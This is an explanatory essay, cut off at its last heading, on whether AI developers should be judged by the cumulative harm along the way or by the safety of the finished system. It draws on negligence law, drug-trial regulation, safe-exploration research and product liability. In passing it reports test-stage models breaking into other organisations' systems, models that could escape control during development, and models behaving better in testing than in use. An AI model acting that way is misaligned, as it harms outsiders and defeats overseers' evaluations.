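# Judging AI developers by the harm done along the way or by the safety of the final system

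## What is being judged: the developer's record or the finished system

People who call an AI developer safe can mean that the system it finally releases is safe, or that the developer did little harm in total, including harm from early versions it trained, tested and let people use. A developer that meets one standard usually meets the other, since a careful company tends to be careful throughout. But a company that arrives at a safe product through mistakes that hurt people meets only the first.

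Under the final-system standard, a developer does well if its finished or released system is safe. Under the cumulative standard, it is responsible for all the harm it causes during development, testing and staged release, as well as afterwards. Both standards have precedents in older fields. Drug regulators protect trial volunteers as well as the patients who later take the drug, while product liability depends largely on whether a product was defective when it left its maker. In July 2026, AI models that were still being tested broke into other organisations' computer systems. Judging developers only by their released products would leave out this kind of harm.

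### The stages of a model's life

A large AI model passes through roughly five stages. In training, the developer uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. In testing, staff and outside evaluators look for what the model can do and how it fails, ideally in an isolated environment. In internal use, the developer uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, whether or not it ever releases the model. In staged release, the developer makes the system available to more people or adds abilities in steps, and corrects it between steps. In general release, the developer opens it to everyone it means to serve.

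The stages overlap a good deal. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies, which build the most capable models, use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, while they continue to test and revise them. The document's definition of internal use also includes a company privately using an already public model with fewer safety filters or wider access, so this stage can continue long after release. Release also takes several forms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, restricted public access and hosted access as strategies for different levels of risk.

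Harm can arise at any of these points. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) stress that a system could escape its developer's control or be stolen while it is still being built. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the public should care about internal use even if every released system is safe. When a released product misbehaves, outsiders notice and the company often fixes it, but that pressure is missing when a system is used only inside the company. Companies also use their best models to speed up the research that produces the next ones. Internal use therefore helps determine what the final systems will be, so it should matter even to someone who cares only about those systems.

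### The arithmetic

Let h_t be the expected harm per use at stage t, and n_t the number of uses at that stage. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of 50 units of harm counts as 5. If T is the last stage, the final-system standard depends on h_T alone. The cumulative standard depends on the sum over all stages:

total harm = h_1 × n_1 + h_2 × n_2 + … + h_T × n_T

In a hypothetical example, Developer A releases its system early and corrects it in public for three years. Developer B spends the same three years looking for failures in closed testing, then releases its system to everyone at once. A unit of harm can represent a million dollars of injury and loss.

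| Period | A: uses per year | A: harm per million uses | A: harm per year | B: uses per year | B: harm per million uses | B: harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 400 | 40 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Year 2 | 200,000 | 100 | 20 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 500,000 | 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Each year of general release | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 3 |

After general release, company A's system causes 1 unit of harm a year and company B's causes 3. But by the day of release, A has caused 65 units and B has caused 6. B's total therefore takes 29.5 years to catch up with A's. Until then, B has the better record even though A has the safer final system.

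How much the 29.5 years should worry A depends on the time horizon. AI developers tend to replace their models within a year or two, and two years after general release A's total is 67 units and B's is 12. A could fairly reply that the saving will continue because its next model will inherit what A learned, but a successor with new abilities may fail in new ways, and then the early harm would start over. Discounting, the economists' practice of giving later harms and benefits less weight, makes A's position worse. At 4 percent a year, a saving of 2 units every year forever is worth 50 units on the day of general release, which is less than the 59 units A has to make up, so A never catches up. People disagree about whether injuries and deaths should be discounted this way.

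The number of uses can also distort the comparison. Suppose A has four times as many customers as B because it started earlier. A then causes 4 units of harm a year and B causes 3, and A's total never drops below B's, even though each use of A's system is safer. It would be odd to hold this against A if those customers would otherwise have used B's product. A fair total needs some estimate of what customers would have done instead.

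The sum also counts each unit of harm equally, whoever suffers it. If A's early users understood the risk and accepted it, one might count their harm at half, which moves the crossing point from 29.5 years to 13.25. If their harm is not counted at all, A is ahead from the first day. If the early harm fell on bystanders who had agreed to nothing, it is hard to justify any reduction. Whatever weights are chosen, most of the people who benefit from A's safer system in year ten are not the people A injured in year one.

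A small chance of catastrophe can outweigh all of this. If either final system could cause a disaster of one million units, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for A's system and 2 in 10,000 for B's, expected harm rises by 100 units a year for A and 200 for B. A now overtakes B after about seven months, and its poor early record hardly matters. If the two probabilities are swapped, A falls behind by a further 98 units every year. Three years without a disaster would give an observer almost no evidence of which case is real, so the verdict depends on the chance of catastrophe, which is the hardest quantity to know.

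This is probably the best argument for looking mainly at the final system, but it assumes that the catastrophe would arrive with that system. If Kierans and colleagues are right that a system could escape or be stolen during development, catastrophic risk has to be counted in the earlier stages too, and a developer could run most of it before releasing anything.

### Who pays, and when the law steps in

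Courts do not add up harm in this way. They mostly deal with one injured person at a time, under one of two rules.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. American courts consider a trade's customs and standards when deciding what care is reasonable, but a defendant can follow custom and still be found negligent. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which cargo was lost because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend a careless early release by pointing out that its rivals also release early.

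*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a well-known formula for negligence but warns that scholars debate it. Under the formula, conduct is negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Judge Learned Hand, who proposed the formula in 1947, used B to mean the burden of taking precautions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reads B more broadly, as the expected utility of the conduct. Suppose A could have spent 10 units in its first year on safeguards that would have prevented 25 of the 40 units of harm. Leaving them out was negligent, and A owes compensation for the 25. Now suppose instead that A could have avoided the harm only by keeping the system closed, which would have deprived users of 60 units of benefit. Under the formula, A was not negligent, and the injured people bear all 40 units of harm themselves.

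Under the broad reading, later benefits can count indirectly in the developer's favor. The same paper discusses whether minor harms along the way would be a problem if an AI agent helped to cure cancer. If B includes the cure, almost nothing done on the way to it is negligent. The paper argues that developers should not be able to forecast their benefits with confidence while pleading that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That seems right, but a court must still decide how much of a hoped-for benefit to count when the developer has been honest about both the benefits and the harms.

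Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. If it covered every injury in the example, A would owe 65 units by general release and B would owe 6. Of the two rules, strict liability is closer to the cumulative standard, because what a developer owes depends on the total harm it causes. Even if a developer's safer system later prevents injuries, neither rule reduces what the developer owes to someone it has already injured.

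The case for strict liability rests partly on the difficulty of proving negligence, which requires an injured person to show what the developer did wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, in part because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar David Vladeck, who suggested in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate the costs of advanced AI. The paper favors examining how the person and the system interacted when a court can reconstruct that, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when the evidence is missing. Even under strict liability, the victim must show that the system caused the injury.

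Very large harms are a further problem because no company can pay for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with the amount capped and only the developer liable. The American nuclear industry has had a liability cap since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As Kierans and colleagues point out, a cap limits what the operator pays but not the damage. If the cap were 1,000 units and a disaster cost one million, the developer would pay a thousandth of the cost, and victims or taxpayers would pay the rest.

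Liability applies after harm occurs, but regulators can also act beforehand by demanding tests, safety plans or approval. A decision to approve a release is a forecast of h_T, and such forecasts are weak for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real use, and that scholars have neglected what should happen afterwards, including who compensates whom. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises a similar concern about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. They cannot rule out unknown risks and may give a false sense of safety. If some failures appear only in use, some people will have to be the first to encounter them. Staged release keeps n_t small while h_t is still unknown, but it does not protect the first group, and it matters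 a great deal whether they knew what they were joining.

### Safe exploration: where researchers measure both

Courts and regulators seldom have figures for both the harm done during development and the safety of the finished system. Researchers often have both in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system improves its policy, a rule for choosing the next action, over thousands or millions of attempts, some of which end in a crash or a fall. Work on "safe exploration" aims to limit the damage done while the system is still learning.

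*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two standards almost exactly. Training starts from a random policy π_0 and moves through π_1, π_2 and so on to π_last. J_c(π_i) is the expected cost of running policy i, where cost is some measure of unsafe behaviour. The ordinary goal is to earn as much reward as possible with the last policy while keeping J_c(π_last) under a limit. But the system also accumulates a cost during training, proportional to the sum of J_c(π_i) over all the policies it tries, and *SHAPO* makes reducing that sum the primary objective of safe exploration. J_c(π_i) corresponds to h_t here, with every policy used equally often. The paper adds a complementary aim of avoiding policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce a run with a very high cost, which is a small-scale version of the catastrophe problem.

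Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues objected in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) that several existing methods were unsafe during training and produced safe policies only at the end. Their own method put an upper bound on the probability of failure at every update, and in simulated robot tasks it cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods. It could not eliminate failures because, as they noted, a system that learns what failure is only by failing has to fail a few times.

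In a driving experiment, the verdicts reverse much as they do for A and B. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained virtual cars on 20 simulated road scenarios with obstacles and traffic, then tested them on ten others. Each collision added one to the safety cost. The DSAC method learned alone by trial and error for a million steps. The PVP method learned for 50,000 steps under a human supervisor, who could take over with a steering wheel and supplied about 15,700 of those steps.

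| Method | Safety cost in training | Safety cost per test episode | Test episodes that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC, learning alone | about 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| PVP, with a human supervisor | about 34 | 0.65 | 80% |

DSAC produced the safer finished driver, but PVP is much safer when training is counted as well. DSAC would have to drive about 41,000 test episodes before its lower crash rate made up for its crashes in training. Part of the gap in training crashes arises because DSAC trained for twenty times as many steps, but it still crashed about eleven times as often per step. The difference in testing is less certain than the difference in training, because the spreads across repeated runs (0.47 ± 0.08 for DSAC and 0.65 ± 0.12 for PVP) just overlap.

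Two other results from the same experiment bear on the choice between the standards. The team's own method, H-DSAC, which combines the two approaches, had a safety cost of about 32 in training and 0.31 per test episode, both lower than its two rivals' costs. So a developer that blames its early harm on the need to learn may have used a poor training method. A method that only copied recorded human driving had the lowest test cost, 0.12 per episode, but it never reached its destination, so a low h_T means little unless the system also does its job.

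Collisions in a simulator don't injure anyone. Li and colleagues went on to train a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians and cyclists, with a person ready to take the controls. A collision there could have injured a bystander, and a count of simulator collisions doesn't measure that risk.

Judging only the final system can also make different records look alike. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested four safety methods on a simulated humanoid robot learning to move forward without breaking a speed limit, with a maximum violation score of 25 per attempt. All four methods were within the maximum at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, finished at 19.3, but its average overshoot during training was more than 25. The only method that stayed within the maximum throughout barely learned the task.

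The measure in that study differs slightly from a plain sum because it counts only the harm above an allowance. With a yearly allowance of 10 units, developer A would have an excess of 40 from its first two years and B would have none. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) are stricter and require the expected harm to stay within the limit in every training episode. They accept poor performance while a system learns, but not unsafe behaviour. Under a rule like this, good years cannot make up for a bad one. They tested their method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, the car roughly doubled the reward it earned and stayed within the safety limit throughout. It began with a cautious policy from a simulator and fell back on it whenever a new action looked too risky. The mathematical guarantee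 depends on having such a policy at the start, and a developer working on a new kind of system may not have one.

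## Clinical trials: protecting people while a drug is still being tested

Someone has to take a new drug before anyone can know whether it is safe for people. Drug law therefore judges how a company tests a drug separately from the drug itself. During trials, regulators and ethics boards review the risks to volunteers. Afterward, the regulator decides whether the drug is good enough to sell. A company can run a trial carefully and find that its drug is useless, or it can produce a valuable drug after injuring volunteers it didn't properly protect.

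The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for drug trials are in Title 21, Part 312, of the federal code (eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*). Section 312.22 makes protecting participants' safety and rights a primary objective of FDA review in every phase of testing. The agency also assesses whether a trial will produce good evidence about the drug, but only in the later phases.

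### The American sequence

The sponsor, usually a drug company, first submits an investigational new drug application with its trial plan and its results from laboratory and animal studies. Under section 312.40, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Even then, section 312.7 forbids the sponsor to promote the experimental drug as safe or effective, distribute it commercially or test the market with it. Section 312.8 lets the sponsor charge participants for its drug only with the FDA's written permission, and only to recover direct costs. An AI company that sells a preview of its next model, partly to find out how it fails, is doing something these rules would prohibit for a drug.

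An ethics board, known in American law as an institutional review board, must also approve the trial. The general federal rules for these boards are in Title 45, Part 46, of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), and drug trials follow the FDA's parallel rules in Title 21, Parts 50 and 56. Under Part 46, a majority of the members present must vote for a study, and at least one member present must have mainly nonscientific concerns. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year. It can suspend its approval if researchers break its conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials cannot overrule the board's refusal to approve a study.

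Under Section 46.111, researchers must first minimise the risks to participants. The remaining risks must then be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. Future patients' interests can therefore count in a trial's favour, through the value of that knowledge. But the board should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research. This asymmetry is probably harmless for most drugs, but it could be serious for an experiment on a powerful AI model. A board following the same rule would credit the knowledge gained and ignore the chance that somebody later uses it to build a dangerous system.

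The law requires informed consent, with narrow exceptions. Under section 46.116, researchers must tell people that they are joining a study, which procedures are experimental, what risks are foreseeable and what other treatments they could have instead. Participants can leave at any time without penalty. Where appropriate, researchers must also warn them that some risks are unforeseeable, and pass on new findings that might change their minds. A consent form may not ask anyone to give up a claim for negligence, so researchers can still be held liable for carelessness after a participant has agreed to the risks.

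The best-known international statement of these principles is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association (WMA) adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024. Under the current text, the purpose of medical research is to generate knowledge, but this "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". The WMA applies the same principles even during public health emergencies, when new treatments are needed most.

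This is compatible with early trials in healthy people, who accept a risk and gain nothing medically, if giving or refusing consent is itself one of the participant's rights. A board can then weigh the knowledge to be gained against the risk to a willing volunteer, but it ordinarily cannot use the value of that knowledge to justify imposing the risk on someone who hasn't agreed.

Human testing of a new drug generally has three phases, which can overlap.

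| Phase | Usual number of people | What the sponsor wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug works for a particular condition, and its common short-term side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | The overall balance of benefit and risk |

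In the notation used earlier, n_t grows only as evidence about h_t accumulates. The number of participants also determines which harms a trial can find. A side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has a 2 percent chance of appearing at least once among 20 people and a 95 percent chance among 3,000. A side effect that affects one in 100,000 has only about a 3 percent chance of appearing among 3,000.

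During the trial, the sponsor must report harm quickly. If a side effect is serious and unexpected, and there is evidence that the drug caused it, section 312.32 requires the sponsor to tell the FDA and all participating investigators within 15 calendar days of determining that it qualifies for reporting. If the unexpected side effect is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify the FDA within 7 days of first receiving the information. "Serious" also covers hospital admission, lasting incapacity and birth defects. The sponsor must also report worrying results from animals, laboratory tests and other organisations' studies. A report is not an admission that the drug was to blame, so sponsors have one less reason to hold back. Each year the sponsor must also list every participant who died, with the cause of death.

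The FDA can stop a trial with a clinical hold, which it may order by telephone. Under section 312.42, it can do so in any phase if participants face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". In Phases 2 and 3 it can also impose a hold if the study's design is clearly too poor to meet its aims. During a hold nobody new may start the drug, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. The sponsor cannot resume until the agency agrees. If the danger is immediate and substantial, section 312.44 requires the FDA to terminate the application at once and hear the sponsor's side afterwards. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the drug's possible benefits, so a toxic drug may be acceptable for people dying of cancer but not for healthy volunteers. The test still concerns the risk to participants, however promising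 the drug may be for everyone else.

Many trials also have a data monitoring committee. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) describes it as an independent body that the sponsor convenes to watch the incoming data. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor decides. According to *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, FDA rules require a committee only for trials under 21 CFR 50.24, which enrol some patients under an exception from informed consent. These patients cannot protect themselves by refusing, so an outside group must watch over them. A similar rule might suit AI tests that expose bystanders to risk without their consent.

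If the trials go well, the sponsor applies to sell the drug, and the regulator's focus shifts from protecting participants to judging the product's merits. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires testing and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed to the next activity, such as releasing a product. The regulator can later change a drug's label, require further studies or take the drug off the market.

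This follow-up has been weak in practice, even though rare side effects are most likely to appear at this stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

### A stopping rule, worked out

Safety boards often use a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which a trial must halt. Setting it in advance matters because a sponsor that has spent years on a drug will be tempted to explain away each bad result as it comes in.

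Suppose that doctors are treating 20 patients for a grave disease and would tolerate serious side effects in 10 percent of them. They expect two cases. They can't sensibly stop at three, because chance alone would produce three or more cases in about a third of such trials. If one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's, the probability of exactly k cases is

P(k) = C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

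where p is the true rate of serious side effects and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 20. With p at 10 percent, the probabilities of zero to four cases add up to 95.7 percent. A rule that stops the trial at five or more cases would therefore halt a tolerable drug 4.3 percent of the time. With p at 30 percent, zero to four cases occur only 23.8 percent of the time, so the same rule catches the dangerous drug 76.2 percent of the time.

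| Stop the trial at | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 10% | If it is 20% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more cases | 13.3% | 58.9% | 89.3% |
| 5 or more cases | 4.3% | 37.0% | 76.2% |
| 6 or more cases | 1.1% | 19.6% | 58.4% |

No threshold avoids both errors. Stopping at four protects participants better than stopping at five, but it abandons a tolerable drug three times as often. A larger trial would separate good drugs from bad ones more reliably, but it would expose more people to the drug.

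The rule's effect also depends on when patients are treated. If doctors treat patients one at a time and wait for each result, at most five people suffer the side effect before the trial stops. With a true rate of 30 percent, this lowers the average number of cases among 20 patients from 6 to 4.6. If the doctors treat all 20 on the same morning, the rule doesn't prevent any cases.

### TGN1412

The worst known failure of this kind happened in London on 13 March 2006, in a trial of the antibody TGN1412. The drug stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell, and the company TeGenero hoped to use it against autoimmune diseases and a form of blood cancer. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues treated the volunteers in intensive care and described what happened to them in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

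Eight healthy men took part in the first human trial, which the contract research company Parexel ran on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug and two a placebo. The staff started a new infusion every 10 minutes. Within 90 minutes all six men given the drug were reacting with severe headaches, muscle pain and nausea. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing kidneys, damaged lungs and abnormal blood clotting. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days.

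The volunteers' dose was 500 times smaller than one that had caused no visible harm in monkeys. Attarwala explained in *TGN1412* (2010) that the company had assumed the drug's target was identical in monkeys and humans, but later work found small differences where the antibody binds. The company had mentioned a possible cytokine reaction in its own briefing document for investigators. Attarwala adds that the first man was already showing symptoms when staff infused the last one. The treating doctors' timings fit this account, since the eight infusions started 10 minutes apart, so the last began 70 minutes after the first, and the earliest headache came after 50 minutes.

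Britain's medicines regulator found no flaw in the trial procedure or the manufacture of the drug, and attributed the reactions to an unexpected biological effect. It did find poor medical records, an inadequately qualified physician, and failures in arranging insurance and early medical cover. Its judgment of the procedure was rather lenient, because if the staff had waited a day between volunteers, the trial would have taken about a week longer and would probably have injured one man instead of six.

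The health secretary also set up an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. Its final report made 22 recommendations, according to Day's *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (2006). According to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, the group advised researchers to dose volunteers one after another, consider carefully whether healthy people are suitable subjects at all, and base the first dose on more than the highest dose that was harmless in animals. It also advised regulators to consult outside experts on applications to test higher-risk drugs.

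The European Medicines Agency published a guideline on first human trials in 2007. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* traces it directly to the TGN1412 trial and notes that the agency revised it after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016. The guideline now has separate sections on whether the animal model is relevant to humans and on how to choose the first dose. It took two disastrous trials to produce this guidance, and the volunteers harmed in them are not the people who will benefit from it.

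Spacing out the doses helps only if harm appears quickly. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that the US National Institutes of Health tested. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher, and a pilot study of 43 patients lasting up to four weeks had shown no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of the Phase 2 trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients had already taken a harmful dose and developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

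### Who pays for injuries in a trial

Even a well-run trial will injure some people, and the European Union and the United States have different rules on compensating them. Article 76 of EU Regulation 536/2014 requires each member state to have a system for compensating participants harmed by taking part in a trial on its territory. The system can be insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement, and the sponsor must use it. National schemes differ in their limits and in whether compensation depends on fault.

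American federal rules do not require compensation for injured participants. Under section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations, if a study involves more than minimal risk, researchers must tell participants whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries. Researchers can meet this requirement by truthfully stating on the consent form that none is available. Injured participants can still sue for negligence, but negligence is hard to prove when an investigation has attributed the injury to an unforeseen biological effect.

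In the earlier example, Developer A owed compensation for 25 of the 40 units of harm from its first year under a negligence rule. Under a scheme that covers every injury from participation, it or its insurer would pay for all 40. The broader scheme seems fairer for research, because participants accepted a risk mainly so that others could benefit, and there is little reason to leave them uncompensated just because nobody was careless.

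### How much of this could apply to AI

Drug regulation is a popular model for AI policy. The psychologist Gary Marcus recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" at a congressional hearing in 2023, and several proposals for licensing AI development or release draw on the same idea. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because of conditions that mostly do not hold for the most advanced AI.

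A drug's molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so the FDA knows what it is approving and can pool data from thousands of patients. But other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after release, and both can change its risks. It is then unclear whether the modified system needs a new approval, or how far the old test results still apply.

The risks of drugs are also much better understood than those of AI. Researchers have measured liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to some of the harms from AI, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. They compare adversarial testing of AI models to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during testing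 than in use, which is not a problem with drug molecules.

AI companies are also harder to monitor than drug companies. The FDA learns about trials on roughly the same schedule as the sponsor, and doctors, hospitals and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug in secret. AI developers are reluctant to share details of their models and may not document all their internal tests. The United States had more than 60,000 government bank examiners in 2022, but no comparable workforce for AI. A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules, although the computing power needed for training might reveal a large project.

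A failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but an unreleased AI model can be stolen, as Kierans and colleagues described. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for some development activities, such as a very large training run, before any release.

They would eventually require approval, but would build towards it through lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and through better and more standardised tests. Drug law developed this way. Under the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act, the federal government could remove therapeutic drugs from the market but could not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became mandatory in 1962. They acknowledge that if AI regulation follows the same path, the worst harms might arrive before the rules are ready.

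The argument about incentives may be the part of the drug-regulation comparison most worth keeping. A drug company tests more because the regulator sets a higher standard than the company would set for itself. The company also has a reason to behave well even when its current product is already on sale, because its profits depend on future approvals. AI developers replace their models faster than drug companies replace drugs, so a regulator that could veto the next model would have considerable influence over how a developer treats people now. Approval would then reward a good record along the way, even though each decision formally concerned a single product.

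*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) argues that companies already test risky systems on the public, and that people in these tests deserve some of the protections that volunteers in drug trials get. It does not borrow the approval process, or call for randomised trials or heavy testing before every release.

Millar and Heppner put informed consent first among the protections. At a minimum, a company would tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a real chance to opt out. Millar and Heppner don't think ordinary user agreements meet this test. One of their cases is a Facebook experiment that altered how many positive or negative posts 689,003 users saw, to measure the effect on their emotions. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent.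 A chatbot company could do better fairly easily by showing each user a clear notice. Consent does much less to protect people who are affected by a system they don't use.

They also want companies to preserve the existing standard of care. In medicine, researchers generally cannot withhold a proven treatment to test a new one. Uber did something comparable in 2018, when it switched off a Volvo's built-in collision detection and emergency braking to test its own self-driving software, and the car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. For AI models, the principle might mean a test version must keep the safeguards of the version it replaces. Companies that use their own models internally with fewer safety filters would have to justify the difference.

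The remaining principle is adverse event reporting. Companies would publish the harms their systems cause, and an industry could agree to halt a test once harm passed a set threshold. This is essentially a stopping rule, and it avoids some of the objections to approval because a company can count injuries without having predicted them.

The calculation for the 20 patients is harder to apply to AI, though, because it holds only if one person's bad reaction doesn't make another's more likely. Copies of an AI model share weaknesses, so someone who finds a way to make one copy misbehave can often use it on all of them. A threshold of five incidents might be far too high if the sixth could affect a million users. For harms like that, a developer would need to stop after a near miss, much as a drug sponsor has to report a worrying animal result before any human has been harmed.

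### The cost of waiting

Critics of drug approval object that delay kills people too. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, then during two extra years of testing, 2,000 people die whom it would have saved. These deaths are easier to overlook than the six men in intensive care because nobody can identify the victims. The same objection applies to delaying an AI system that could prevent accidents or speed up medical research. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks.

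The objection is weak when applied to the protections for participants. Asking for consent, reporting a death within 7 days and waiting a day between volunteers add days or weeks to a process that takes years. Most of the delay comes from the large trials required before approval, and the law includes measures to limit it. Section 312.7 forbids sponsors from unduly prolonging a trial once they seem to have enough data, and some patients can get experimental drugs outside a trial. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators now approve most or all new drugs in some fields on early indicators, such as whether a tumour shrinks, without waiting to see whether patients live longer.

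The main reply is that nobody knows in advance which drugs will save lives. Suppose a new drug has an 80 percent chance of saving 1,000 people a year and a 20 percent chance of killing 3,000 a year, and two years of testing would show which it does. Waiting for the results would lose 0.8 × 1,000 × 2 = 1,600 expected lives. Releasing the drug immediately would lose 0.2 × 3,000 × D = 600 × D expected lives, where D is the number of years before someone notices the harm and withdraws the drug. Testing first is better if D is more than about two years and eight months.

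The disagreement depends largely on how quickly people can detect and reverse a mistake after release. The unfinished follow-up studies suggest that regulators should not assume D is small for drugs. For AI, D depends on the type of harm. If a chatbot gives obviously dangerous advice, users may notice within days and the company can correct the model for everyone at once, which makes early release easier to defend. If someone steals and copies a model, the company can't withdraw the copies, so D has no upper limit.

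## Product liability: a defect judged at the moment of release

Product liability comes close to judging only the final system, one injury at a time. Drug regulators decide in advance whether a product may be sold, whereas product liability applies after a product has injured someone. The court considers whether the product was safe enough when it left its maker. If it was, the maker usually owes nothing under product liability law, even if its prototypes injured people the year before. A good record during development does not excuse a defect in the released product.

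Judging a product by its condition at release is difficult with AI for two reasons. Companies keep changing a model after release, so there may be no single date on which to judge it, and a model can do damage before anyone has bought it.

### The three kinds of defect in American law

American product liability is mostly state law. Its best-known summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts can depart from it, and states follow it to different degrees. The Restatement recognises three kinds of defect.

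A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the plant cracked. Liability for these defects is truly strict, but the rule will rarely matter for AI, because every copy of a model is identical. A claimant could argue that a model departs from its design whenever it breaks the developer's published rules of behaviour. But every copy would do the same, so a court might well treat that as a design defect.

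A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and not using that design made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant normally has to show what the alternative was. For a medical chatbot, the alternative might be the same model with a filter that catches dangerous drug doses.

A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks. A company normally can't use a warning in place of a safer design that it could reasonably have adopted.

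Although product liability is called strict, claims about design and warnings depend on what was reasonable, so they resemble negligence claims. In the earlier example, the safeguards that would have prevented 25 of Developer A's 40 units of first-year harm were a reasonable alternative design, so A is liable for those 25 units, as it would be in negligence. The people who suffered the other 15 recover nothing unless they can identify a further design that A should have used. Some states use a test that is more favorable to claimants, which asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

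A could have avoided all 40 units by waiting, but courts rarely accept "don't sell it yet" as an alternative design. The *Restatement* leaves room for a narrow exception for products so dangerous and so nearly useless that nobody should sell them, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. A useful but immature chatbot is far from meeting that description. Product liability is therefore a poor way to pursue the main complaint against A, that it released its system too early.

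### Why courts look at the time of sale

Under the *Restatement*, a maker is liable only if the product was defective at the time of sale or distribution. The usual reason is that the maker no longer controls the product after that. A car's owner may neglect the brakes or fit the wrong tyres, and the maker can neither prevent this nor charge for the risk. It would also be unfair to judge a design by knowledge the maker didn't have at the time, and if each improvement made all the older models defective, companies would have a reason to stop improving.

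This rule favors A. Suppose a first-year user was injured by a failure that A had fixed by the third year. If the technique that fixed it didn't exist in the first year, the early system probably had no design defect, and A owes that user nothing. The people whose injuries taught A how to build the safer system may therefore have the weakest claims.

The argument from control is much weaker for a hosted model, because the company runs it on its own computers and can change it for every user overnight. It is therefore odd to treat the release date as the day the product left the company's control. American law has dealt with this mainly by adding duties that arise after the sale.

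### Warnings and fixes after the sale

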